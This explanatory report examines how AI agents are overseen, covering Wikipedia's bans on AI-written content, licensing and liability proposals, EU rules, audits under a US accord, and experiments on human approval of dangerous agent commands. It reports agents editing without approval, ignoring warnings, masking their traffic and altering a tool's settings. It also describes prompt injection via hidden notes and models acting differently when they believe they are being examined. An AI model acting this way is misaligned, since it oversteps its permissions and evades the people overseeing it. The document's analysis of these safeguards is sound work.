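Editors of the English Wikipedia have been far less welcoming to language models. In August 2025, they began allowing suspected AI-generated articles to be nominated for speedy deletion. Later that year they adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a review by Wiki Education, which trains new contributors. In March 2026 they banned the use of models to generate or rewrite article content, by 40 votes to 2 according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming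 Articles* (2026). Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing or to help with translation. One editor said the mood had shifted from "cautious optimism" to "genuine worry", according to Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026).

Earlier that month, editors had dealt with an agent called TomWikiAssist. *TomWikiAssist*, a piece in The Wikipedian, a newsletter about Wikipedia, describes how the agent wrote several articles, including a competent summary of a forecasting project called Long Bets. Volunteers recognised the style as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The agent then disclosed that it was an agent running on Claude and said it took responsibility for verifying what it added. No human had reviewed the individual edits. An editor blocked it as an unapproved bot. According to Gizmodo, the agent later acknowledged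 on its own blog that it hadn't filed for approval. Its operator called the ban an overreaction.

To stop the agent, one editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and the agent went quiet. About a week later another editor tried the string again and it failed, apparently because the operator had since changed the agent's code. Editors also blocked the agent's account, and the block held because Wikipedia's own software enforced it. Blocked accounts can normally still edit their talk pages, but when the agent used its page to complain about an editor's conduct, editors removed that access too. This supports the advocates' view that limits should rely on permissions rather than on text addressed to the model. But the block applied only to Wikipedia, and the agent carried on the dispute on its blog and on a social network for AI agents.

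Wikipedia treats language models differently partly because of the kind of mistake they make. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that co-founder Jimmy Wales acknowledged in June that newer models fabricate less, but still called the problem "very, very bad". Wiki Education has warned that the sources cited in AI-written text often don't support its claims. An editor has to find and read the source to discover this, which takes much longer than spotting an obscenity.

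Another worry is that agents can work without rest. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* quotes Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the March rule, as saying that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day". An agent that edits at a human pace can avoid the attention that a very fast bot attracts. The bot policy covers slow agents too, but editors have to notice them first. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and routed its traffic through home internet connections.

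In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, described edits by agents that it believes OpenAI operated (*OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects*). Almost all were tests on practice pages, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so the agents could use it to fetch data from other sites. Nobody had sought approval. The foundation found no breach of its systems, though it thinks the agents' heavy traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. OpenAI said it was reviewing the activity with Wikimedia and had not verified the link to the outage, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*. The foundation wants site owners to be able to identify agents easily, since its volunteers have to clean up after them.

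None of these agents had conditional autonomy in the way ClueBot NG does, because they had no approved task and no operator who had accepted the conditions. Their behaviour is a good argument for limits, but it can't show how an approved language-model agent with a narrow task would have performed.

### How far the precedent carries

ClueBot NG does little besides revert suspected vandalism on Wikipedia. When it removes a good edit by mistake, any editor can restore it. General agents are harder to judge from a trial.

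| | ClueBot NG | TomWikiAssist | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Reverts edits | Wrote articles, edited pages, argued with editors, published blog posts | Reads accounts, pays refunds, sends emails |
| Who can see its mistakes | Anyone | Anyone, after checking the sources | The shop, and sometimes the customer |
| How people undo them | Restore the edit | Remove the text from Wikipedia; they can't remove the blog posts | Sometimes recover the money; they can't unsend the email |
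| Who can stop it | The operator or an administrator | Administrators on Wikipedia, only the operator elsewhere | The shop |

Editors can learn a lot about ClueBot NG's next thousand reverts by checking a few hundred earlier ones, but checking a few hundred well-formatted citations by TomWikiAssist would have shown them almost nothing about how it would respond to a block.

Reversibility also offers less protection when mistakes are hard to notice. An editor can remove a false sentence from an article as easily as an insult, but only once somebody knows that it is false. Until then, readers may believe it and repeat it. A deployer who counts an action as reversible therefore has to ask how long a mistake would go unnoticed, as well as whether the software can undo it.

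The precedent is strongest for single tasks. Wikipedia's volunteers approve each task a bot performs, rather than the bot itself, and the shop could do the same. A refund has an amount, a recipient and a ceiling, so a policy engine can check it much as editors can check a formatting bot. Writing an email in the agent's own words is closer to writing an article. The shop could restrict the agent to a fixed message confirming the refund and have an employee approve anything else.

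Wikipedia also has a safeguard that neither Nispel nor Infosecurity Magazine's article requires. After a public trial, the Bot Approvals Group, rather than the bot's operator, decides whether the bot is ready. Wikipedia's bots are therefore a precedent for outside permission as much as for enforced limits.

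## The case for requiring outside permission first

Most deployers of AI agents decide for themselves when an agent is ready, unlike the operators of Wikipedia's bots. Supporters of outside permission want a separate body to test the agent, license it for stated tasks, audit it afterwards and revoke the licence if the agent does badly. They also want the law to settle beforehand who pays for any harm.

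One reason to require outside permission is that the deployer keeps the savings from dropping review while other people bear part of the risk. The publisher of medical summaries weighed an editor's time against corrections and lost subscriptions. That calculation leaves out the harm to a reader who takes the wrong dose because of a bad summary, unless she sues or tells others. A publisher could therefore correctly conclude that review loses money, even though it would be worthwhile if the reader's harm were counted.

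A deployer also sees little beyond its own agent's record. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 2,000. A clinic that tries the agent on 500 patients has a 78 per cent chance of seeing no such mistake. A licensing body that collects reports from 50 clinics of that size could expect about twelve of them.

### A licence for clinical AI

The most detailed licensing proposals come from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software as a medical device. This suits a tool that reads one kind of scan, because testers can measure how well it does a fixed set of tasks. But a generative model can interpret lab results, set doses and counsel patients. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, an essay in Health Affairs, Eric Bressman (2026) argues that such a model is more like a clinician than a device. He was responding to a Utah pilot in which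 software renews prescriptions without a doctor. He objects that companies set their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and promise to study performance later.

Bressman and three co-authors set out an alternative in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a model would first have to pass tests of defined skills. It would then work under supervision at an accredited health system, much as a new doctor does in a residency. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. A hospital could set tighter limits than the licence, and could switch the model off if its results fell below a threshold.

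The model would be retested every year with updated tests, and a board would review its clinical results and hear complaints. The board could put a model on probation, demand changes, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it would publish a list of the models it had acted against. Liability would depend on the model's autonomy. For high-risk functions, or under a restricted licence, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable. Developers would become liable as their models gained autonomy, which would happen mainly in lower-risk work.

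Supporters of licensing disagree about the entry test. Alon Bergman, who endorsed the idea with two co-authors in *JAMA* in April 2026, told Penn LDI that a model should score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. Bressman thinks such exams no longer mean much, because a model can excel at test questions and still invent facts, flatter its user or behave unpredictably with real patients. He seems to be right. An exam can keep out weak models, but it can't detect most of the faults that worry him, so those have to be caught mainly during the supervised period. Bergman's plan also includes such a period, with clinicians reviewing a set number of cases, and its licences would expire after a year or two.

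How strict a licence is depends on who writes the rules. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for US states from the conservative Cicero Institute think tank, would also create a licensing board, but any rule that restricted what AI may do or limited entry to the market would need a two-thirds vote of that board. In *Healthcare workers warn*, published by the American union AFT, nurses and physicians object that the bill could give agents work that licensed clinicians now do and weaken protections for patients. A deployer licensed by such a board would have outside permission, but patients might not learn much about safety from the licence.

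### Liability when nobody is driving

The UK has already passed a law that combines permission with liability for self-driving vehicles. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle needs authorisation before it may drive itself on British roads. The law firm Browne Jacobson describes the safety threshold as driving at least as carefully and competently as a human. Each vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet this threshold, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing*. The authorities can suspend an authorisation urgently or withdraw it.

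That entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act uses the term "user-in-charge" for a person who sits ready to take the controls while the vehicle drives itself. With some exceptions, that person commits no offence through the way the vehicle is driving. If there is no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to run the service. This is almost the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the law protects the human who was closest to the accident but had little control over it. Under an earlier Act, from 2018, the insurer compensates an injured person without waiting for companies to settle who was at fault, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

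*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, would apply the same principle to AI agents, so that liability follows control. It sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. Users would generally be liable at the lower three levels, and liability would move towards developers at the top two.

Ordinary law provides some remedies. A victim can sue for negligence, but has to show that someone's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. That is difficult when one company trained the model, another built the software around it and a third deployed it. The victim may not know that an agent was involved. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but courts usually reserve it for exceptionally dangerous activities. Interface suggests that only agents at the highest level, and perhaps some at the level below, might qualify.

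The refund agent shows why control is hard to assign. If an employee mistypes the refund ceiling, the shop had control and should pay. If the agent tells a customer that her warranty has expired when the record available to it shows otherwise, the model's developer may have been better placed to prevent the mistake. But the shop chose to let the agent write emails in its own words. The shop is partly a developer and partly a user, while Interface places everyone in one category or the other.

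Interface also sees a moral hazard in its own principle. If less control always meant less liability, a company could protect itself by choosing the most autonomous agent available and supervising it as little as possible. Interface therefore wants users to remain liable for careless decisions about which agent to deploy and how to oversee it. This matters more for agents than for cars, because no authority has certified that an agent is safe. There is also little evidence that the British scheme works, since self-driving vehicles were not yet in use on British roads when Interface published the brief in April 2025.

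Liability might make prior permission unnecessary for the refund ceiling, because a court can easily put a figure on a bad payment. Courts have more trouble with immaterial harm and with purely economic losses such as a missed job opportunity, which Interface expects agents to cause often. An insurance payout also can't restore readers' trust in a newspaper, although the newspaper at least has a reason to protect its own reputation. Shambaugh, whom an agent attacked in public, would have had to find its anonymous operator before he could sue anyone. Prior permission is therefore most useful where the victims are outsiders and money is a poor remedy.

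### What the rules require now

The European Union's AI Act regulates many uses of AI but rarely requires outside permission. Most of the duties that matter here apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and for judging whether someone can repay a loan. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, providers assess their own compliance. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

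Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically. Under Article 14, they must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to a degree that fits the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on the system, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

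Article 14 does not generally require per-step review. The Act has a rule of that kind for one use, remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where, with some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. For other high-risk systems, conditional autonomy can comply if a competent person is able to intervene. But it might not comply if the agent completes irreversible actions before the overseer could stop or override them.

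None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, is voluntary and lets deployers decide whether an agent is ready without outside approval. Under it, organisations should assess and limit an agent's risks beforehand, make particular people accountable, apply technical controls, and inform and train users. Deployers choose the checkpoints where a person must approve an action, and they should audit whether that oversight works.

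Financial regulators have begun to address AI agents specifically. In its annual report of December 2025, FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, warned that agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended. It suggested that firms track what agents do and consider where a person should be involved. This is guidance under existing rules, and a broker doesn't need FINRA's permission to use an agent.

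### What America's AI auditors will examine

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) promised to let outsiders check their work when they signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee of the board. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

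The auditor is supposed to assess whether a developer's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Some of those controls should stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways, which matters to anyone who gives an agent a password. But the accord doesn't require the auditor to visit the shop, test its refund ceiling or find out whether anyone reads the audit trail. Crowell & Moring doubt that the accord's reach is settled, since far more companies deploy models than train them. Bergman has a similar complaint about a separate federal plan to review powerful models before release. He argues that the plan examines the model, whereas the risk to patients depends on how a clinic uses it.

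The accord also doesn't specify who may be an auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) points out that the accord doesn't define independence or set rules for conflicts of interest, so a firm could audit controls it had helped design. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* also reports that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

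OpenAI showed what its version will look like on 16 November, when it announced agreements with four outside assessors and linked them to the accord. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
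| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Narrower than the broad survey METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

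OpenAI says these first assessments focus on training and internal use. None covers agents working for OpenAI's customers. Mowshowitz adds that none checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, and that the access falls well short of the "employee-level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than promised.

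The work could still help deployers. If Apollo found that a model can hide its intentions from a monitor, every company that relies on such monitors would want to know. Apollo says that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Deployers would learn about the model, but would still have to test their own tools and limits.

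### Delay, expertise and monthly updates

Waiting for a licence can also harm people. Bergman describes rural clinics that have lost most or all of their doctors, whose patients wait weeks or drive for hours to be seen. Supporters of licensing reply that patients already receive treatment during the supervised period, while evidence is being gathered. They also want one national standard, so that developers don't need approval from every state. AI health companies are lobbying for that too, according to GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*, which suggests that they object more to needing a separate licence in each state than to needing a national one.

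Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what the agent could do wrong. A licence pays for itself if

p × d × H > C

where p is the chance that the agent has a serious fault, d is the chance that the examiners find it, H is the harm it would otherwise do, and C is the cost of the licence and the wait. Suppose a licence for the refund agent costs $10,000 and takes 90 days, during which the shop goes on paying someone $25 an hour for ten hours of approvals a day. C is then $32,500. If one agent in ten has a serious fault and the examiners find half of those, H has to exceed $650,000. An agent that wrongly paid out $500 on every one of its 400 daily requests would need more than three days to lose that much, and the shop would probably notice sooner. A licence makes little sense here. For an agent that sets drug doses, a single undetected fault could easily do more harm than that, and patients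 would suffer most of it.

Regulators may also lack the expertise to judge an agent. Krywko writes in the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit. In the same article, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results become less certain as evaluators move from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together. Models can also behave differently for an examiner. Transluce found that they tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee, though the effects were small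 on average.

A licensing body could hire some of this expertise. Bressman would use health systems that already know AI well, and Bergman would charge developers fees, as the FDA does. But paying for experts doesn't make them independent. Chiodo worries that auditors who work inside a company will make friends there and find it harder to criticise the company. The body needs less expertise when the task is narrow. An accountant could probably test a refund ceiling, but couldn't certify a general-purpose agent for everything its users might ask it to do.

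The hardest objection to answer is that models change faster than licences do. If a developer updates its model every month, a yearly test covers one version in twelve. Desai describes a new certification scheme for agents that repeats its technical tests every quarter, which would still miss two versions in three. A deployer could stay on the licensed version until the next one passes, but would go without improvements in the meantime, including security fixes. The British approach gives a named company a continuing duty to keep its vehicles up to standard. This avoids part of the problem because the duty applies to every version, but it still relies on the company to notice when an update has made things worse.

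A licence could instead cover the limits around the agent, which change less often than the model does. If the policy engine refuses every refund above $500, it will do so whichever version of the model makes the request, so an examiner who has tested that rule need not retest it each month. The shop has no such rule for deciding whether an email is true. Each new version of the model could make different mistakes in judging emails, and an old licence would be little help in predicting them.

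## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

Under all three positions, a person still has to judge at least some of the actions that no rule settles. In 2026, Anthropic ran a large test of how often people stop the bad ones, and the rate was very low.

### One dangerous command in an ordinary session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 testers whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

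The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, the automatic check that can replace manual approval in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands the testers approved, and that the testers refused 6 it allowed. By subtraction, 137 commands were stopped by both.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
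|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A deployer who used both and stopped any command that either refused would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the check alone.

People are a useful second line of defence only if they catch dangerous commands that the software misses. Testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the software check blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (about 5 per cent). If their misses were unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. Six is a small count, but it suggests that commands that get past the check also tend to look harmless to people.

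Testers also did worse as sessions got longer, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. At thirty seconds an approval, the employee at the online shop would pass her fiftieth prompt within half an hour, with more than nine hours left. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random, and the testers who got through fifty prompts may have been approving quickly from the start.

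### How far to trust the result

With 1,053 testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. The doubts are about the set-up.

The testers were not working on their own projects. A developer who approves the wrong deletion can lose a week's work, but a tester loses nothing and may have assumed, correctly, that the study environment was safe to break. That would make testers less careful than people at work. However, they knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, which might have made them more careful. It isn't clear which effect was larger, so 13.6 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the rate in a shop, let alone a clinic.

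Anthropic also sells the product, and it began making auto mode the default a week after publishing the result. The test used the kinds of commands that Anthropic's engineers had designed the check to block. People might have done better on actions that only the user had the information to recognize as dangerous.

A deployer also needs to know how often safe commands are blocked, but Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for either the testers or the check in this experiment. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for real traffic of 0.4 per cent false positives and 17 per cent false negatives. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, pointed out that even in the experiment the check would have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

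Still, people would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the software. The participants had nothing at stake, which might explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. The experiment is good evidence that people clicking through a stream of commands miss most of the dangerous ones. It can't show that software beats careful human review, because nothing in the set-up made careful review likely. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

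### Why users reject plans but approve commands

Anthropic's data show that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This proves little by itself, since most commands are probably safe and a perfect reviewer might approve just as many. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval.

A plan is usually written in ordinary language and shown before the work starts, and the user knows best whether it is what she wanted, whereas a command appears in the middle of the work and may be hard to read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes give the reviewer much more information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py,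 which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Weak user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports of trouble it examines. In 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups.

However, users probably reject plans mostly because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, rather than because they have spotted a danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they step in, 65 per cent chose a misunderstanding or wrong direction, and only 34 per cent chose a risky or destructive command. Someone who rejects 39 per cent of plans may be good at getting what they want but no better than the testers at spotting a command that wipes a disk.

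Plan review would also do little for the refund agent. Its plan is the same every time (look up the account, pay, send the email), and the danger is in the amount, the recipient or the wording. A person who approves a plan at the start also can't foresee a malicious message that the agent reads halfway through.

The same survey suggests that developers who carefully review an agent's code are not necessarily as careful about approving its actions. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others it was 67 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who had not (70 per cent against 43 per cent). Heavy users may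 both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action.

These percentages come from volunteers describing their own habits, so they may not hold for developers generally. Inspecting diffs, the line-by-line display of what an agent has changed, was associated with closer review of some risky actions.

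### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had opted in to sharing data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

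Those are shares of flagged sessions, so they may not reflect how common serious harm is in each mode. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode has 100,000 sessions, of which 63 end in serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the share with serious harm is 6.3 per cent. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, perhaps because blocked attempts attract attention, the share is 2.4 per cent, even though harm is equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions each mode had or how many its systems flagged.

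Users also choose their mode. Someone about to change a live database may choose manual approval because mistakes in that work would do more damage.

A manual session also doesn't guarantee that a person saw the harmful command. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Users who write such rules don't necessarily trust the agent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, and they advise designers not to treat it as a lasting preference. The comparison of flagged sessions therefore shows that serious harm gets through manual approval as people actually use it, but it doesn't show how much of that harm auto mode would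 prevent.

### From approving to interrupting

Many experienced users have stopped approving each step. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than new users do, and also interrupt the agent more often.

Interrupting works only if somebody is watching at the right moment. Over three months, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. A user who first checks after 45 minutes can't prevent a deletion in the third minute. If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, as the study estimated, a run of 500 actions would contain about four, and the study doesn't show that people interrupt at those four.

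The agent also stops on its own. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most difficult tasks as on simple ones, and on complex tasks it asks questions more often than people interrupt it. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* lists the most common reasons as offering a choice between approaches (35 per cent), gathering diagnostic information (21 per cent) and clarifying a vague request (13 per cent). Like rejected plans, these pauses are mostly about what the user wants.

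Interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). The agent may have needed less help, or the staff may have been paying less attention. Anthropic counted interventions but not the dangerous actions that people missed, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

### Why reviewers stop looking

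Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) link it to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. They argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills that oversight needs. Much of the evidence in their position paper comes from chatbots, essay-writing and people's own accounts of their work. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment fits their argument, but a decline within one session suggests tiredness or habit rather than lost skill.

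A reviewer who stops looking may also be responding sensibly to experience. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, doubting any particular output can feel irrational when a system is right 99.7 per cent of the time. Suppose one in 1,000 of the refund agent's actions is dangerous. At thirty seconds an approval, the employee works for eight hours and twenty minutes for every dangerous action she sees. If she catches 13.6 per cent of them, the shop pays for about 61 hours of review per catch, which few employers would knowingly do.

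Laws that require human oversight don't remove this problem. The EU's AI Act will require that overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay alert to over-reliance on those systems. Mitchell and colleagues, citing Ben Green and others, object that such frameworks give little indication of whether a person can realistically do what they require at each decision. A deployer could train its reviewers and give them authority to refuse, and they could still catch only one dangerous action in seven.

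Both the commentary and the position paper favor changing the reviewer's job over urging reviewers to be more careful. Mondaq's commentary calls memos telling people to "review carefully" theatre, and recommends random checks that reviewers can't anticipate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, rotating staff between tasks, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. They would also plant known errors in the agent's work, so that the deployer can use missed errors to identify when a reviewer needs a rest or retraining. Most of these proposals come from other fields and still need to be tested with agents.

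Another remedy is to ask less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them, and proposes that people decide at set points, depending on an action's risk and reversibility. Suppose a fresh reviewer catches 17 per cent of the dangerous actions she sees and a tired one catches 5 per cent. By the earlier formula for selective review, the limits have to pick out only about 30 per cent of the dangerous actions for the fresh reviewer to catch as many as a tired reviewer who sees them all. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of reviewer fatigue, in which sending people more actions can make an agent less safe.

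But a reviewer who catches 17 per cent of dangerous actions still misses about five in six. As well as getting fewer requests, she needs to be able to see what is wrong with the ones she still gets.

### Giving reviewers more to go on

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into report.csv, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only that request has no reason to refuse.

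Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, using one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
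| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last display showed the reviewer, for instance, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. She then had to decide whether that broke the user's instructions. Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the information. The benefit of organising it is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 malicious requests with each of the last two displays.

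Differences this large could decide whether review is worth paying for. The medical-summary publisher in an earlier section breaks even if its editor catches 53 per cent of serious errors. Reviewers with the short description caught 45 per cent of the malicious requests, and those with the best display caught 76 per cent. Checking summaries is a different task, but an editor who can see the source probably has a similar advantage over one who sees only the agent's text.

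The volunteers had an unrealistic advantage, though, because every second request was malicious. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) used a somewhat lower proportion. People without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those asked to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the 7. Some of the 7 were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 per cent approved. Excluding that call, they blocked 68 per cent.

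People stopped 45 to 76 per cent of bad requests when half were bad, about 60 per cent when 7 in 18 were, and 14 per cent when there was only one in a whole session. The people, tasks and dangers also differed, so this doesn't prove that rarity was the cause, but it fits the idea that people stop looking for things they seldom find. Dangerous requests are even rarer with a good agent.

Yan also tested whether asking less often helps. For a second group, a model handled 8 harmless actions and left 10 for each participant to review, including all 7 that went too far. This group blocked 53.9 per cent of those 7, slightly fewer than the group that saw everything, though the difference may be chance. Selective review did not help here, but answering all 18 prompts took only a couple of minutes, hardly long enough for anyone to tire.

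A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked for. They blocked only 40 per cent of the actions that went too far. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133. This is a warning to deployers, because limits that mostly send actions to a person for approval protect nobody unless that person refuses.

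All three of Yan's groups reported feeling highly in control. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in three studies of 12 people each at Microsoft. A redesigned record of the agent's work helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

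An agent under an attacker's control can exploit that. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks in fields such as healthcare and hiring, with agents the researchers had secretly compromised. In one case, a hidden note in a résumé skewed the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6 per cent of participants noticed anything wrong, and technical experts were often easier to deceive. The warnings that worked interrupted people and were easy to verify. Hossain and colleagues reduced this risk by displaying facts from a recorder outside the agent. A doctor who approves a prescription based on the agent's own summary of the patient's notes lacks this protection.

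### What would settle the question

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on human oversight use artificial checking tasks. A better trial would follow people doing their own jobs for several weeks, with something to lose if they approve a bad action. The organisers would plant dangerous requests at random moments, make them as rare as they are in real work, and prevent them from running. They would count both the dangerous requests that people catch and the harmless ones they refuse. Ideally, the organisers would not be selling an agent or an automatic check.

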